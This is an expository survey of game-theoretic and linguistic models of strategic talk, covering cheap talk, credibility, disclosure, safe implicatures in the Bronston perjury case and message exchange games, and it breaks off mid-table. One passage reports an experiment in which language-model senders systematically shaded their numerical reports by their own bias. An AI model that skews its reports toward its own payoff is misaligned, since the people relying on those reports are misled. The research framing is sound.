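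Asher, Paul and Venant (2016), in *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, argue that the sender in a zero-sum game should say nothing if speaking reduces the sender's payoff even slightly. Candidates in a debate do speak, although debates look zero-sum.

Talk can be uninformative on one point and useful on another. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller knows how much each good is worth to the buyer and wants to make a sale, but doesn't care which good he sells. Praise for either good alone would be uninformative, since he would praise it anyway. But he has no reason to lie about which of the two is better. In the example, the values of the two goods and of buying nothing are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the seller says which good is better, his chance of a sale rises from a half to two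 thirds, and the buyer gains too.

A receiver may also be able to get honest reports by comparing what two senders say. If two engineers know the right sum and cannot coordinate, the council can threaten that, if their reports differ, it will do something both would hate. Each then has reason to be honest as long as the other is. This is the familiar reason for questioning suspects separately. The method requires a threat that is bad enough for both, which a questioner does not always have.

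### When to believe an unexpected message

In cheap-talk models, a message means only what the players' strategies make it mean, so there is always an equilibrium, known as *babbling*, in which it means nothing. If the sender picks messages at random, the receiver may as well ignore them, and if the receiver ignores them, the sender may as well pick them at random. This equilibrium exists even when the two want exactly the same thing.

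Real speakers already share a language, so they can say something unexpected and still be understood. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) calls such a message a *neologism* and asks only whether the receiver should believe it. Suppose a sender unexpectedly announces "my type is in the group *G*". Farrell treats the claim as credible if the types in *G*, and no others, would do better than they do in the equilibrium if the receiver believed it. He rejects the equilibrium if any such credible claim exists.

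The test rules out babbling between people whose interests align. If the people across the river were ignoring the lanterns, the watcher could shout "They're coming by sea!" The listeners should believe this, because only a watcher who had seen boats would want them to.

Farrell's test removes too much in the engineer's case. Suppose the council expects one of her three messages, and she says instead, "The right sum is at least $756,000." If the council believed her, it would spend $878,000, halfway between $756,000 and $1 million. She would prefer this to $733,000 only if her claim were true, so the claim is credible. But once the council accepts such claims, it will take "major work" alone to mean between $467,000 and $756,000, and will spend about $611,000. An engineer who knows that the right sum is $700,000, and would like $750,000, then does better by falsely claiming that it is at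 least $756,000. Every equilibrium of the engineer's game fails Farrell's test because of some such claim, and Sobel accepts the economist Matthew Rabin's argument that the test is too strict.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel use a narrower test that works better. They ask only whether the lowest type would want to reveal herself. Suppose the right sum is zero, so the engineer would like the council to spend $50,000. With three messages the council spends $67,000, which she prefers to its spending nothing. With only two messages it would spend $200,000, and with babbling $500,000. In either case she would rather admit that the bridge needs no work, and the council could believe her because the admission goes against her known bias. So only the three-message equilibrium passes. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) also arrive at a single, informative equilibrium. They assume that higher types send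 higher messages and show that players who keep adjusting to each other end up there.

People seem to reason somewhat as Farrell suggests. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, had people play games designed to test his criterion. Participants played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it met the criterion. The credibility of a new message predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium, and receivers behaved as if they understood why.

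### Speakers who can hide the truth but not lie

In cheap-talk models, senders can say anything. In a second family of models, which economists call *persuasion* or *verifiable disclosure* games, senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, traces these models to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In Sobel's version, the sender's message names a set of types that must include the true one, so it can be vague but not false.

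The main result is that all the private information is revealed. Suppose used cars have inspection scores from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and the law lets sellers keep the score secret but not misstate it. Buyers pay according to the score they expect. If all the sellers kept quiet, buyers would expect a 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their scores. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That leaves the 1s and 2s, and the 2s would rather show their score than be taken for a 1.5. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by showing their score, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has a 1. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

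Unravelling requires that everyone agrees on which types are better and that good types can prove what they are. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she has at least a certain level of skill, but she cannot prove that she is no better, because she might be playing badly on purpose. This matters only if she wants to seem unskilled.

The unravelling argument applies directly to Bronston. A witness who fears a perjury charge is in roughly the position it describes, since he can be vague but dare not lie. If he had never had a Swiss account, he could safely have said so. The lawyer knew that this answer would suit the witness best, and that the witness must know whether it was true. So by this argument the lawyer should have inferred from the reply about the company's account that the answer was "yes". Grice's reasoning leads from the same reply to "no", because Grice's listener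 asks what a helpful witness would mean by it, while the economists' listener asks which kind of witness would need to say it.

This fits Burger's view that a competent questioner should notice an unresponsive answer and ask again, but it does not show that the reply failed to imply "no". A listener could understand the reply as a denial and disbelieve it because it was not plainer. The perjury threat also only roughly approximates a rule that makes lying impossible. Kartik's title points to the intermediate case, in which people can lie but face some penalty for it.

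### Senders who reveal too much

Experiments suggest that senders in these games convey less information as interests diverge, but often still more than the theory allows even in its most informative equilibrium. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) cites several laboratory studies for this finding, including one by Cai and Wang in 2006.

They ran the engineer's game with eight language models as senders. Each model received the payoff rule, the size of its bias and a number between 0 and 1, then wrote a short message. The researchers used 200 numbers for each combination of model, bias and instructions, and scored how much the messages revealed from 0 (nothing) to 1 (which of 20 equal bands the number fell in). These are the averages for seven of the models, leaving out one that often ignored the required format.

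| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in that equilibrium | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. Telling them to maximise their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, the models built for step-by-step reasoning gave a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, and the others almost never did. So some of the models could work out the equilibrium code but did not use it unprompted.

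The scores are high because the receiver was a statistical procedure that had learned from the models' own messages how to undo the exaggeration, so it would be misleading to call this honesty. A person who took the numbers at face value would have chosen exactly the action the sender wanted. Adding the bias is therefore the best possible strategy against such a person, though a poor one against a receiver who corrects for it.

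### How linguists have used these games

Linguists took up signalling games partly because payoffs can represent any degree of common interest. De Jaegher and van Rooij (2011), in *Game-theoretic pragmatics under conflicting and common interests*, survey models of conflict and classify them by whether the signals are direct, costly, noisy or imprecise. They argue that the same classification works for speakers who share interests. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2012), in *Relevance in cooperation and conflict*, use games to ask what happens to implicatures when listeners partly or wholly stop presuming cooperation. They focus on *speaker-relevance*, or what is relevant from the speaker's side, and also ask why people usually communicate cooperatively.

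Other models drop the assumption that both players have already reached an equilibrium. In *iterated best response*, players reason about each other in a limited number of steps. For example, suppose a teacher can say either "some passed" or "all passed", and it is equally likely that all the students passed and that only some did.

A level-0 teacher picks any true word at random. If only some passed, she has to say "some", and if all passed, she says "some" half the time. A level-1 listener assumes he is hearing such a teacher. When she says "some", he puts the chance that not all passed at two thirds and draws the usual implicature. A level-2 teacher foresees this, so if everyone passed and she wants to hide it, she says "some", which is true but leads him to believe that not all passed. A level-3 listener knows that she would say "some" in either case, so he learns nothing from the word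 about whether all of them passed.

A speaker can misdirect a listener without lying and without sharing a goal with them. She only needs to think one step ahead of a listener who assumes she is being straightforward. The trick fails if the listener thinks one step further.

The level-3 listener no longer draws the implicature either, yet Justin, who is at least as suspicious, still takes Janet to be denying that she saw Valentino. Asher and colleagues mention that iterated best response allows a speaker to misdirect a less sophisticated receiver. They don't want to explain their examples this way, because they think such conversations can happen between fully rational people who know each other to be rational. They conclude that strategic conversation needs a different kind of game. Asher and Lascarides keep the signalling game, but their listener tries to work out what the speaker has publicly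 committed to rather than what is true.

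## Public commitments and when an implied answer counts as given

A *public commitment* is content that others can hold a speaker to because of what the speaker said, whether or not the speaker believes it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Charles Hamblin. Asher and Lascarides use it to distinguish what an opponent conveys from whether to believe it, which they accuse Griceans of failing to do.

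In Settlers of Catan, players trade resources, but only one of them can win. During one online game, a player asked whether anyone would give some clay for wheat, and another replied, "Sorry have none of that!" She had two clay. *A Cognitive Model for Conversation* (Asher and Lascarides, 2012) observes that people interpret this as a negative answer even if they know she had clay. But in many models of dialogue, understanding an assertion means attributing the asserted belief to the speaker, so someone who could see her cards would have to conclude that she believed she had no clay.

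In the logic they propose, a person's beliefs must be consistent with each other but their commitments need not be, because people can declare anything. Suppose a witness testifies on Monday that he spent all of 3 May in Rome, and on Tuesday that he spent it in Paris. He has committed himself to both claims. A lawyer can use the contradiction against him without knowing which claim he believes, if either.

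Speakers normally believe what they commit to, but not always. The economists' models address *credibility*, or how far a listener should rely on this default. Their argument that Bronston must have had an account concerns what is true, and doesn't show that he committed himself to a "yes". Asher and Lascarides make a similar point about a witness who says "I refuse to answer". Listeners may reasonably infer that the true answer would incriminate him, but he has not committed himself to it.

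### How a reply becomes an answer

Speakers also commit to more than their sentences contain. When Bronston said "No, sir", listeners knew he was denying that he had Swiss bank accounts because they connected his words to the question just before them. Asher and Lascarides generalise from this example. They assume that each contribution to a conversation normally bears at least one *coherence relation* to something earlier, and that the speaker commits to this relation as well as to the sentence. Their theory of discourse has about 30 such relations, and several can link a reply to a question. Suppose a lawyer asks, "Did you close your Zurich account in 1964?"

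| Relation | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | answers in so many words | "Yes." |
| Indirect answer | implies an answer | "I was still writing cheques on it in 1965." |
| Not enough information | implies that they don't know | "I don't remember." |
| Correction | denies something the question takes for granted | "I never had an account in Zurich." |
| Plan correction | rejects the purpose of the question | "I refuse to answer." |
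| Plan elaboration | suggests a way to find out | "My accountant would know." |
| Commentary | remarks on the question | "That's an interesting question." |

If the listener knows that a remark responds to a question but not which relation connects them, a default applies. The remark is normally an indirect answer. In symbols, with α for the question and β for the reply,

(?(α, β) ∧ question(α)) > IndirectAnswer(α, β)

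Here ?(α, β) means that β is connected to α in some unspecified way, and A > B means "if A, then normally B". The default is overridden if the words cannot imply an answer, as with the senator's spokesman's remark about gifts. It does not apply if the reply is unconnected to the question. For example, if Bronston had said "I would like some water", he would have implied nothing about accounts.

This reverses Grice's order of explanation. The lawyer assumes by default that the remark about the company is an answer, then works out which answer it could imply. An indirect answer has to follow from assumptions that both parties share. "Yes" doesn't follow, because people don't generally assume that employees have accounts at their company's bank. "No" follows if Bronston mentioned everyone relevant who had an account, so the lawyer takes that as the answer. Justin can interpret Janet's remark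 about mononucleosis in the same way, without assuming that she wants to help him.

### Why opponents bother to answer

The default still needs a justification that works between opponents. Asher and Lascarides originally justified it by Gricean reasoning, which does not apply here.

In *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing*, Traum and Allen proposed that a question obliges the hearer to respond, whatever the hearer's own goals. They noticed that strangers will tell you the time even if they have no interest in whether you find out. A request likewise obliges the hearer to accept or reject it, and someone whose remark was not understood ought to repair it. Obligations differ from expectations because others can hold people to account for breaking an obligation, whereas there is often nothing wrong with doing something unexpected. Politicians at press conferences are obliged to respond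 but don't share the questioner's goal, so they try to respond without revealing the answer.

Traum and Allen built these rules into a computer system that helped people plan rail freight, such as getting a boxcar of oranges to Bath by 8 a.m. The system dealt with any obligations before it pursued its own intentions. It and its users worked toward the same goal, so it did not test the rules on opponents. The rules also explain only why Janet replies to Justin at all, since she could have met her obligation by refusing to answer.

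Asher and Lascarides appeal instead to politeness. In Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory, people have *face*, which includes their standing with others and their freedom from imposition. Answering a question shows that you take the questioner seriously, and volunteering extra information shows this even more. Ignoring what someone has just said is an affront. A watching judge or jury will also think better of a witness who answers.

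Asher and Jason Quinley modelled such considerations with *trust games*, in which one player gains by relying on another to return a favour. A small game from Asher and Lascarides's paper shows how this might work. If one person asks a question and the other answers indirectly, each gets a payoff of 1. If the other does not answer, the questioner gets 0 and the respondent gets −1. If nobody asks anything, both get 0. The respondent does better by answering, and the questioner, who can foresee this, does better by asking. In a courtroom, the incentive to answer is stronger because there will be more questions, and a witness who gets a reputation for stonewalling will suffer for it.

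This explains why a witness with something to hide would rather seem to answer than refuse. It works less well for people who have stopped caring about politeness. When someone answers a question about missing keys by shouting "Screw you, I was at work all day!", the reply is an affront but still implies "no". Perhaps listeners learned the default in politer conversations and apply it out of habit. That would make it a convention rather than a consequence of the speaker's interests in each case, and it would bring the account closer to the view of Griceans who think that cooperative talk must come first.

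Politeness and trust are meant to support only rhetorical cooperativity, the middle of Asher and Lascarides's three levels. They argue that it is independent of the highest level, Gricean cooperativity. Janet is cooperative in the rhetorical sense but not the Gricean one. For the reverse case, they imagine two friends who both want to eat at a restaurant called Chop Chop. One says, "Let's go to Chop Chop by car," and the other replies, "But there's no parking." The friends share a preference, but the reply rejects the plan, so Asher and Lascarides classify it as rhetorically uncooperative. This conflicts with their own definition, which counts a move as rhetorically cooperative if a fully cooperative speaker might make it. A helpful friend would point out that there is no parking. The restaurant example is therefore not good evidence that one level can occur without the other, though Janet's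 case is.

### "Only my company had an account"

A listener may be right to interpret a reply as an answer and still be unable to hold the speaker to it. Bronston could have said later, with some justification, "I never said I didn't have a bank account." He could have claimed that he was only adding to his earlier "No, sir," which is not the natural interpretation but is coherent and fits his words.

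Suppose Bronston had instead said, "Only my company had an account, for about six months, in Zurich." "Only" contrasts the company with a set of alternatives, which the listener has to find in the conversation. The question was about Bronston himself, so he is the obvious alternative. If the set includes him, the sentence means that he had no account, and he would contradict himself if he later answered "yes" to "Did you ever have a Swiss bank account?" He might conceivably have meant "only my company, and no other film company", but nobody would believe that.

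Asher and Lascarides call an implicature *safe* if a listener can reliably treat it as one of the speaker's public commitments. They say the implied denial is safe in the version with "only" and unsafe in the version Bronston actually used. Safety is separate from credibility. The denial with "only" would have been false but on the record, and they think it would have supported a conviction for perjury.

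### The small game

To explain the difference, they model the exchange as a signalling game with two changes. The sender's type is the kind of speaker Bronston is, rather than a fact about the world. One type likes to misdirect his questioner, and the straightforward type prefers not to. The receiver's action is to choose an interpretation consistent with Bronston's words. The table gives the lawyer's payoff first and Bronston's second.

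| What Bronston says, and how the lawyer takes it | Misdirecting Bronston | Straightforward Bronston |
|---|---|---|
| The Zurich reply, counted as an answer | −2, 1 | 2, −1 |
| The Zurich reply, not counted as an answer | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| "I refuse to answer" | 0, −2 | 0, −1 |
| "No" (in the larger game only) | 2, −3 | 2, −1 |

The lawyer does best when he counts the reply as an answer and Bronston is straightforward, because he then has an answer on the record. If Bronston is misdirecting him, the lawyer loses by counting it, because he is wrong about what Bronston committed to. The misdirecting Bronston gains if the trick works. In the small game he does worst by refusing to answer, since he loses the trust of those watching without misleading anyone. The straightforward Bronston gains trust but risks a perjury charge if he answers, and avoids the charge but loses trust if he refuses,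 so Asher and Lascarides give him −1 either way.

Let *p* be the probability, in the lawyer's view, that Bronston wants to misdirect him. If both types would give the Zurich reply, then counting it as an answer is worth

−2*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 4*p*

to the lawyer, and not counting it is worth 0. He should count it if *p* is less than a half. Asher and Lascarides argue that considerations of politeness and trust make it reasonable to think so. At *p* = 0.25, counting the reply is worth 1.

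Bronston has no reason to change his behaviour either. The misdirecting type gets 1 from the Zurich reply and −2 from a refusal. (The paper's running text gives these payoffs as 2 and 0, which lead to the same choice.) The straightforward type gets −1 from both. So the lawyer is rational to take Bronston to have said "no", even though he knows Bronston may be trying to mislead him.

They also list an equilibrium in which the straightforward Bronston refuses to answer and the lawyer still counts the Zurich reply. This fails their own conditions, because if only a misdirector would give the reply, the lawyer loses 2 by counting it and should stop. There is an equilibrium in which the lawyer doesn't count the reply, the misdirector gives it anyway, and the straightforward type refuses to answer. So the small game allows the natural interpretation but does not require it.

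### Adding a plain "no"

According to Asher and Lascarides, the lawyer mistakenly considered too few of the things Bronston could have said. He overlooked the possibility that Bronston had thought of saying "no" and decided against it. The last row of the table adds the option of saying "no", which is the worst one for the misdirector because a plain answer doesn't let him mislead with true words.

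Bronston did not say "no", which a misdirector would almost never say. A straightforward witness who wanted to deny having an account could do so for certain by saying "no", whereas the Zurich reply would leave him depending on the lawyer to draw the implicature. The missing "no" is therefore evidence that Bronston is a misdirector, and the lawyer should raise his estimate of that probability from *p* to *p*′. If *p*′ is more than a half, 2 − 4*p*′ is negative, and the lawyer does better not to count the reply as an answer. A misdirector still prefers the Zurich reply, since it now brings him −1, against −2 for a refusal and −3 for a "no".

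The general definition uses *permissible extensions*. Let *G* be a game with speaker types *T*, probabilities Pr, signals *S*, interpretations *M* and payoffs *U*. A larger game *G*′ is a permissible extension of *G* if it has the same players and meets three conditions.

- *T*′ = *T*, *S* ⊆ *S*′ and *M* ⊆ *M*′. The types stay the same, and the game may gain signals and interpretations but not lose any.
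- *U*′(*t*, *s*, *m*) = *U*(*t*, *s*, *m*) for every outcome that was already in *G*.
- Pr′(*t*) = Pr(*t* | the speaker sent none of the new signals).

Let α\*(*s*) be the receiver's interpretation of signal *s* in equilibrium. The interpretation *m* is a safe representation of what the speaker committed to if and only if α\*(*s*) = *m* remains optimal for the receiver in every permissible extension that includes a signal entailing *m*. That is, a listener can safely hold you to an implied message if they would still interpret you that way after asking why you didn't say it outright.

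The test needs only signals that spell out the message in question, whereas Farrell's test for credibility assumes that a message is available for every possible group of types. The third condition holds the lawyer's beliefs about Bronston fixed, except for what the lawyer learns from the missing "no". If the lawyer could change those beliefs in other ways, he would be inventing a new interpretation rather than testing the old one.

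The sentence with "only" passes. Once the listener connects it to the question, it denies as firmly as "no" does that Bronston had an account, and "no" also depends on the question for its meaning. A misdirector would gain nothing by choosing "only my company" over "no", so the lawyer learns nothing from the choice and has no reason to change his mind.

On this account, the lawyer correctly understood what Bronston was implying, but instead of relying on it he should have pressed for a direct answer, as Burger said a competent lawyer would.

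### What justifies the update?

The verdict depends on the lawyer's estimate rising above a half. Let *q* be the probability that a straightforward Bronston would have said a plain "no", and assume that a misdirecting one never would. By Bayes' rule,

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*))

If the lawyer starts with *p* = 0.25, the results are as follows.

| Chance that a straightforward witness says "no" (*q*) | Updated chance of misdirection (*p*′) | Value of counting the reply (2 − 4*p*′) |
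|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 9/10 | 0.77 | −1.1 |

The reply becomes unsafe only if a straightforward witness would say a plain "no" more than two-thirds of the time. If the lawyer is more trusting and starts with *p* = 0.1, the threshold rises to eight-ninths.

The payoffs do not support any such figure. The straightforward Bronston gets −1 whatever he says and however the lawyer takes it, so he has no reason to prefer "no" to the Zurich reply. If he never says "no", the equilibrium from the small game survives and the implied denial is safe. Asher and Lascarides also suggest a version of their test that compares preferences, in which an implicature passes if every type of speaker likes the original signal at least as much as the explicit one. By the payoffs in the table, the misdirector prefers the Zurich reply and the straightforward type is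 indifferent, so the reply passes this version, although they want it to fail.

The payoffs are easy to repair by giving the straightforward Bronston −1.5 instead of −1 when the lawyer doesn't count his reply. A plain "no" is then never worse for him than the Zurich reply, and it is better if there is any chance that the lawyer won't count the Zurich reply. He will always say "no", so the lawyer can conclude that anyone who gives the Zurich reply is misdirecting him.

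But this goes too far, because honest people often imply answers. Politeness gives them a reason to, since mentioning the company's account is forthcoming. An honest witness could also be both forthcoming and explicit by saying "No, but the company had one". This reply also entails the answer, so it belongs in the larger game. How often honest witnesses leave out the "no" depends on how people talk and can't be derived from the payoffs. It might well be less than one time in three under oath and much more than that at dinner.

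The straightforward witness also poses a problem. Asher and Lascarides assume that the lawyer thinks Bronston had an account whichever type he is, which is why an answer exposes even the straightforward type to a perjury charge. His plain "no" would then be a lie. But a man who had an account and disliked misleading people would say "yes" or refuse to answer, and we have no reason to expect him to commit perjury two times in three.

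The update makes better sense if the straightforward witness never had an account. He can safely say "no", whereas a witness with something to hide would risk prosecution by saying it. Economists reason the same way about sellers who keep their inspection scores secret. This reasoning justifies the update well, but it conflicts with Asher and Lascarides' view that we have to identify a commitment before we can ask whether it is credible. Here the lawyer must first estimate how likely Bronston is to be hiding something.

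Two listeners could also disagree about whether the same reply counts as an answer. Suppose honest witnesses say "no" three times in four. A lawyer who starts with *p* = 0.25 ends with 0.57 and does not count the reply, while one who starts with 0.1 ends with 0.31 and counts it. It is odd for a public commitment to depend on how suspicious the listener is, so a court would presumably need to ask what a reasonable listener would think.

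We can also reach the verdict by changing the stakes. The table treats a wrongly counted answer as being as bad as a rightly counted one is good. If the mistake loses the lawyer 10 instead of 2, counting the reply is worth 2 − 12*p*, which is negative for any *p* above one in six. A lawyer with *p* = 0.25 should then ask again, even if he learns nothing from the missing "no". Clark (2013), in *Trust and Risk in Games of Partial Information*, similarly proposes that the solution to games about implicature depends on how far the players trust each other and how much risk they will tolerate. This fits the intuition that a casual listener can let the Zurich reply pass and a lawyer cannot. But it does not explain why "only" makes a difference unless we add that the lawyer is much less likely to be wrong about it.

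### Preferences instead of payoffs

Asher and Lascarides acknowledge that their games do not show how the lawyer could get from the small game to the larger one, or why he failed to. Game theory also requires a complete set of payoffs for every type of speaker, and people in conversation rarely know that much about each other. They therefore add a symbolic version of the model, in which listeners reason with incomplete lists of preferences and fill the gaps with defaults.

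A dinner example shows how such lists work. Ann will choose the food and Bob the wine. Ann prefers fish to meat, and wants white wine with fish and red with meat. Bob doesn't mind what they eat but has the same views about wine. Two rules turn these statements into a ranking. Violating more preferences is worse than violating fewer, and violating a preference that others depend on is worse than violating one of those others. So Ann's ranking, from best to worst, is fish with white, fish with red, meat with red, and meat with white. They should end up with fish and white wine.

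In the small version of Bronston's case, he wants the lawyer to count his reply as an answer, and he would rather refuse than give the Zurich reply if the lawyer won't count it. He should therefore give the Zurich reply to a gullible lawyer, who treats whatever a witness implies as part of the record, and refuse to answer a sceptical one. But he may not know which kind of lawyer he is facing.

When the lawyer adds "no" to the list, he asks why Bronston avoided it. He concludes that a clear answer would have forced Bronston either to lie under oath or to admit something damaging. So the lawyer revises his view of what Bronston wants, and then how he himself prefers to interpret the reply. Asher and Lascarides compare the lawyer's mistake to hearing that something is a bird and concluding that it flies, without checking whether it is a penguin.

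The comparison is apt, and the symbolic version describes the change of mind that the games leave out. But they say they do not give the formal details of the lawyer's reasoning about why Bronston avoided "no". The payoffs failed to justify that same step, so it rests on informal argument in both versions.

### When preferences align

The symbolic version also lets Asher and Lascarides explain where Grice's principles come from. They call a game *Grice Cooperative* if its players normally meet two conditions. First, a player who makes a particular kind of remark has the purpose that goes with it. Someone who asks a question, for example, wants a true and informative answer. Second, a player who believes that the other prefers something prefers it too. Asher and Lascarides then state four results, all of which hold by default and so allow exceptions.

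- Fact 1: in a Grice Cooperative game, people are sincere about their beliefs, intentions and preferences, listeners believe the answers to their questions, and people adopt each other's declared goals.
- Fact 2: if people follow all these principles, the game is Grice Cooperative.
- Fact 3: Lewis's signalling games, in which the players want the same thing, are a special case, provided the players also maximise their payoffs, try to share their commitments and make coherent contributions.
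- Fact 4: in a Grice Cooperative game, the best interpretation is normally both safe and credible.

Facts 1 and 2 together mean that following Grice's principles and having aligned preferences are equivalent. The argument for Fact 2 starts with you declaring that you want something. If you are sincere, you do want it, and if it is possible, you intend it. By cooperativity, I then intend it too. Since people intend only what they prefer, given their beliefs, I must share your preference. The same argument applies to preferences that depend on other preferences.

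The proof of Fact 1 is less convincing. To show that a cooperative speaker believes what they say, Asher and Lascarides assume that people want to believe something exactly when they want it to be true. But a doctor who tells you that your leg is broken wants you to believe it, and you would want to believe it if it were true, though neither of you wants your leg to be broken. People who want the same things still plausibly have little reason to lie to each other, but the proof does not establish this for bad news. Since the result is only a default, exceptions like the false story that protects a surprise party do not refute it.

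Fact 4 explains why most people never need to test whether an implicature is safe. In one of Asher and Lascarides's examples, a customer calls a box office and asks, "Do you have two tickets to the opera in the dress circle?" The clerk replies, "I can give you two tickets together in the stalls." The customer infers that there are no such tickets in the dress circle, much as the lawyer inferred that Bronston had no account. Like the lawyer, the customer can ask why the answer was not just "no".

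Here the clerk has an innocent reason to answer indirectly. Both the clerk and the customer want the customer to get tickets, so both prefer an indirect answer that identifies some tickets to a bare "no", and a bare "no" to a refusal. The clerk would therefore give the same answer even if "no" were also an option, and the customer can treat the dress circle as unavailable. Hobbs and Robinson (1979), in *Why Ask?*, had already distinguished replies like the clerk's, which serve the higher goals behind a question, from those that only answer it.

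A real clerk might want to get rid of seats in the stalls. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the clerk is hiding seats in the dress circle for this reason and would never say "no" outright, and that honest clerks say "no" one time in five. By the same formula, the chance of misdirection then rises only to about 6 per cent. If honest clerks said "no" 19 times in 20, it would rise to 51 per cent, and the customer would have to ask again.

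## Message exchange games: conversation judged by a third party

By Asher and Lascarides's test, a lawyer who gets an unsafe answer should ask again. But their game ends once the lawyer has interpreted the reply, so it can't model what happens after he asks again. Asher and colleagues designed *message exchange games* for conversations that continue and are judged by a third party.

### What one question and one answer leave out

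Part of the case for message exchange games is that cheap talk is useless between players with completely opposed interests, so candidates in a debate would have no reason to speak. A modeller can avoid this result by giving the players some shared interests, but must then justify the payoffs, which is hard when speakers may be insincere.

Suppose Bronston had said a plain "no" and the lawyer had accepted it. If accepting the answer means believing it, the lawyer will not accuse Bronston of perjury. If it means publicly treating Bronston as committed to "no", the lawyer may know that the answer is false and accuse him on the next turn. After his actual reply about Zurich, Bronston could respond to such an accusation by saying that he never committed himself to "no". His payoffs therefore depend on whether the lawyer's response is a private belief or a public act, and on what both men say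 later. The distinction does not matter between sincere, cooperative speakers, because they commit themselves to what they believe and their listeners believe them.

In another example, with lower stakes, someone who is moving house asks a colleague, "Are you available on Thursday afternoon? I need help moving in." The colleague replies, "I have a very important meeting on Thursday." This is true, but the meeting is early in the morning and the colleague is free that afternoon. The person moving knows the colleague is lazy and thinks the excuse is probably hollow.

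In a signalling game, the mover should accept the excuse only if it is likely enough to be genuine. Let *G* be what the mover gains by accepting a genuine excuse instead of challenging it, and *L* what the mover loses by accepting a hollow one. Accepting is rational only if

P(genuine) × *G* ≥ P(hollow) × *L*

and therefore only if P(genuine)/P(hollow) is at least *L*/*G*. This is the core of their Proposition 1. The general version allows for many types of speaker, with *L* as the loss for the deceiver's actual type and *G* as the largest gain for any honest type. If the loss is five times the gain, a genuine excuse must be at least five times as likely as a hollow one.

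The preprint of December 2016 prints this ratio upside down, as gain over loss, which would mean that people need less assurance when a deception would cost them more. The proof in its appendix supports loss over gain, as does the end of the proof in the version that Asher and colleagues published in 2017. (A correction in January 2018 only restored the funding information and acknowledgments.)

Proposition 1 implies that the colleague's trick should fail, because the mover thinks the excuse is probably hollow. But the mover might still say "OK, too bad". The mover could instead ask, "So you are not available on Thursday afternoon?" The colleague might then admit to being free, or might snap, "I just said I have a meeting." Suppose the help is worth 10 to the mover, a quarrel is worth −4, and the colleague will back down with probability *r*. Asking again is then worth 10*r* − 4(1 − *r*),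 or 14*r* − 4. If *r* is below 2/7, the mover should drop the matter, even if certain that the colleague is free.

A signalling game can reproduce this result if the modeller lowers the payoff for challenging the excuse. But the model then doesn't show the reason for backing off, and both people appear to want the mover to give up. Asher and colleagues conclude that the model should include the later turns. They are right, though this example needs only two more turns, not an endless conversation.

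### The Jury

In message exchange games, opponents who don't expect to persuade each other talk to impress a third party, the *Jury*. In an election debate the Jury is the electorate, and in Janet and Justin's quarrel it may be Janet or Justin. Asher and colleagues name the jury of the court as the Jury in Bronston's case. No jury sat at the bankruptcy hearing, but one judged the exchange later, at his trial for perjury. The Jury does not speak. It is an abstract scoring rule, which the basic model assumes to be rational, unbiased and competent in the language.

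A Jury gives Janet a reason to reply even without Justin's goodwill. If she refuses without explanation, he can argue that she has something to hide. She can defend a refusal, for instance by saying the question is insulting, but he can then attack that defence. To win, a player must be ready to reply to every attack, including attacks on her replies.

### Why there is no last turn

Suppose Justin and Janet both know that their conversation will last exactly ten turns and that Janet will speak last. On the tenth turn she can refuse to answer without fear of retaliation. Justin foresees this, so he has no reason to cooperate on the ninth turn, and Janet therefore has none on the eighth. This reasoning, called *backward induction*, continues back to the first turn and implies that Justin should never have asked his question. The argument depends on there being a last turn, so it does not apply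 to a game without one.

Real conversations end, but Asher and colleagues reply that opponents have to plan as if theirs will not, because neither knows who will have the last word. However, a finite conversation can create this uncertainty if its ending is unknown. If every turn has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, the conversation will last ten turns on average, and nobody can identify the last turn in advance.

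Their better reason for using infinite games is convenience. The modeller need not choose a maximum length, and can represent a finite conversation as one in which the players agree to stop and then repeat a "stop" symbol forever. Games with a judge can also be finite. The main examples in *Conversation Games and a Strategic View of the Turing Test* (2025) are "verdict games", in which players guide a conversation through several stages and a judge with no strategy of their own gives a yes-or-no verdict based only on the dialogue.

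### Moves, plays and winning conditions

The game needs a stock of moves, *V*. A move describes what a speaker says or how it connects to something earlier, so "no" as an answer to the last question is different from "no" as a correction. Each player *i* has a copy of the stock, *V*ᵢ, whose moves bear that player's name. Players 0 and 1 take turns, and in each turn a player makes one or more moves, but only finitely many. The result is a *play*, an infinite sequence of labelled moves. The set of all such sequences is (*V*₀ ∪ *V*₁)^ω, where ω means that they are infinite. The game is defined as

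((*V*₀ ∪ *V*₁)^ω, Win₀, Win₁)

where Winᵢ, the *winning condition* of player *i*, is the set of plays that count as success for that player. In a zero-sum game, every play is a win for exactly one player. When two people draft a paper together, their winning conditions may be identical.

A *strategy* specifies what a player will say next after any possible conversation so far. It is a *winning strategy* if she wins whenever she follows it, whatever her opponent says.

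The labels distinguish these games from the *Banach-Mazur games* on which Asher and colleagues based them. In a Banach-Mazur game, two players also take turns extending an infinite sequence, but the winning condition does not depend on who contributed what, so a lawyer could win by making Bronston's confession for him.

### Four kinds of goal

Asher and colleagues classify goals by the pattern a play must have.

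| Goal | Example | The play must satisfy | What a finite conversation can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A job candidate wants someone to mention the important theorem she has proved | At some turn, it happens | A win |
| Avoid | Bronston wants never to commit himself on whether he had an account | At every turn, it does not happen | A loss |
| Reach and stay | Richard Feynman wants to get to the topic he has prepared and stick to it | From some turn on, it holds at every turn | Neither |
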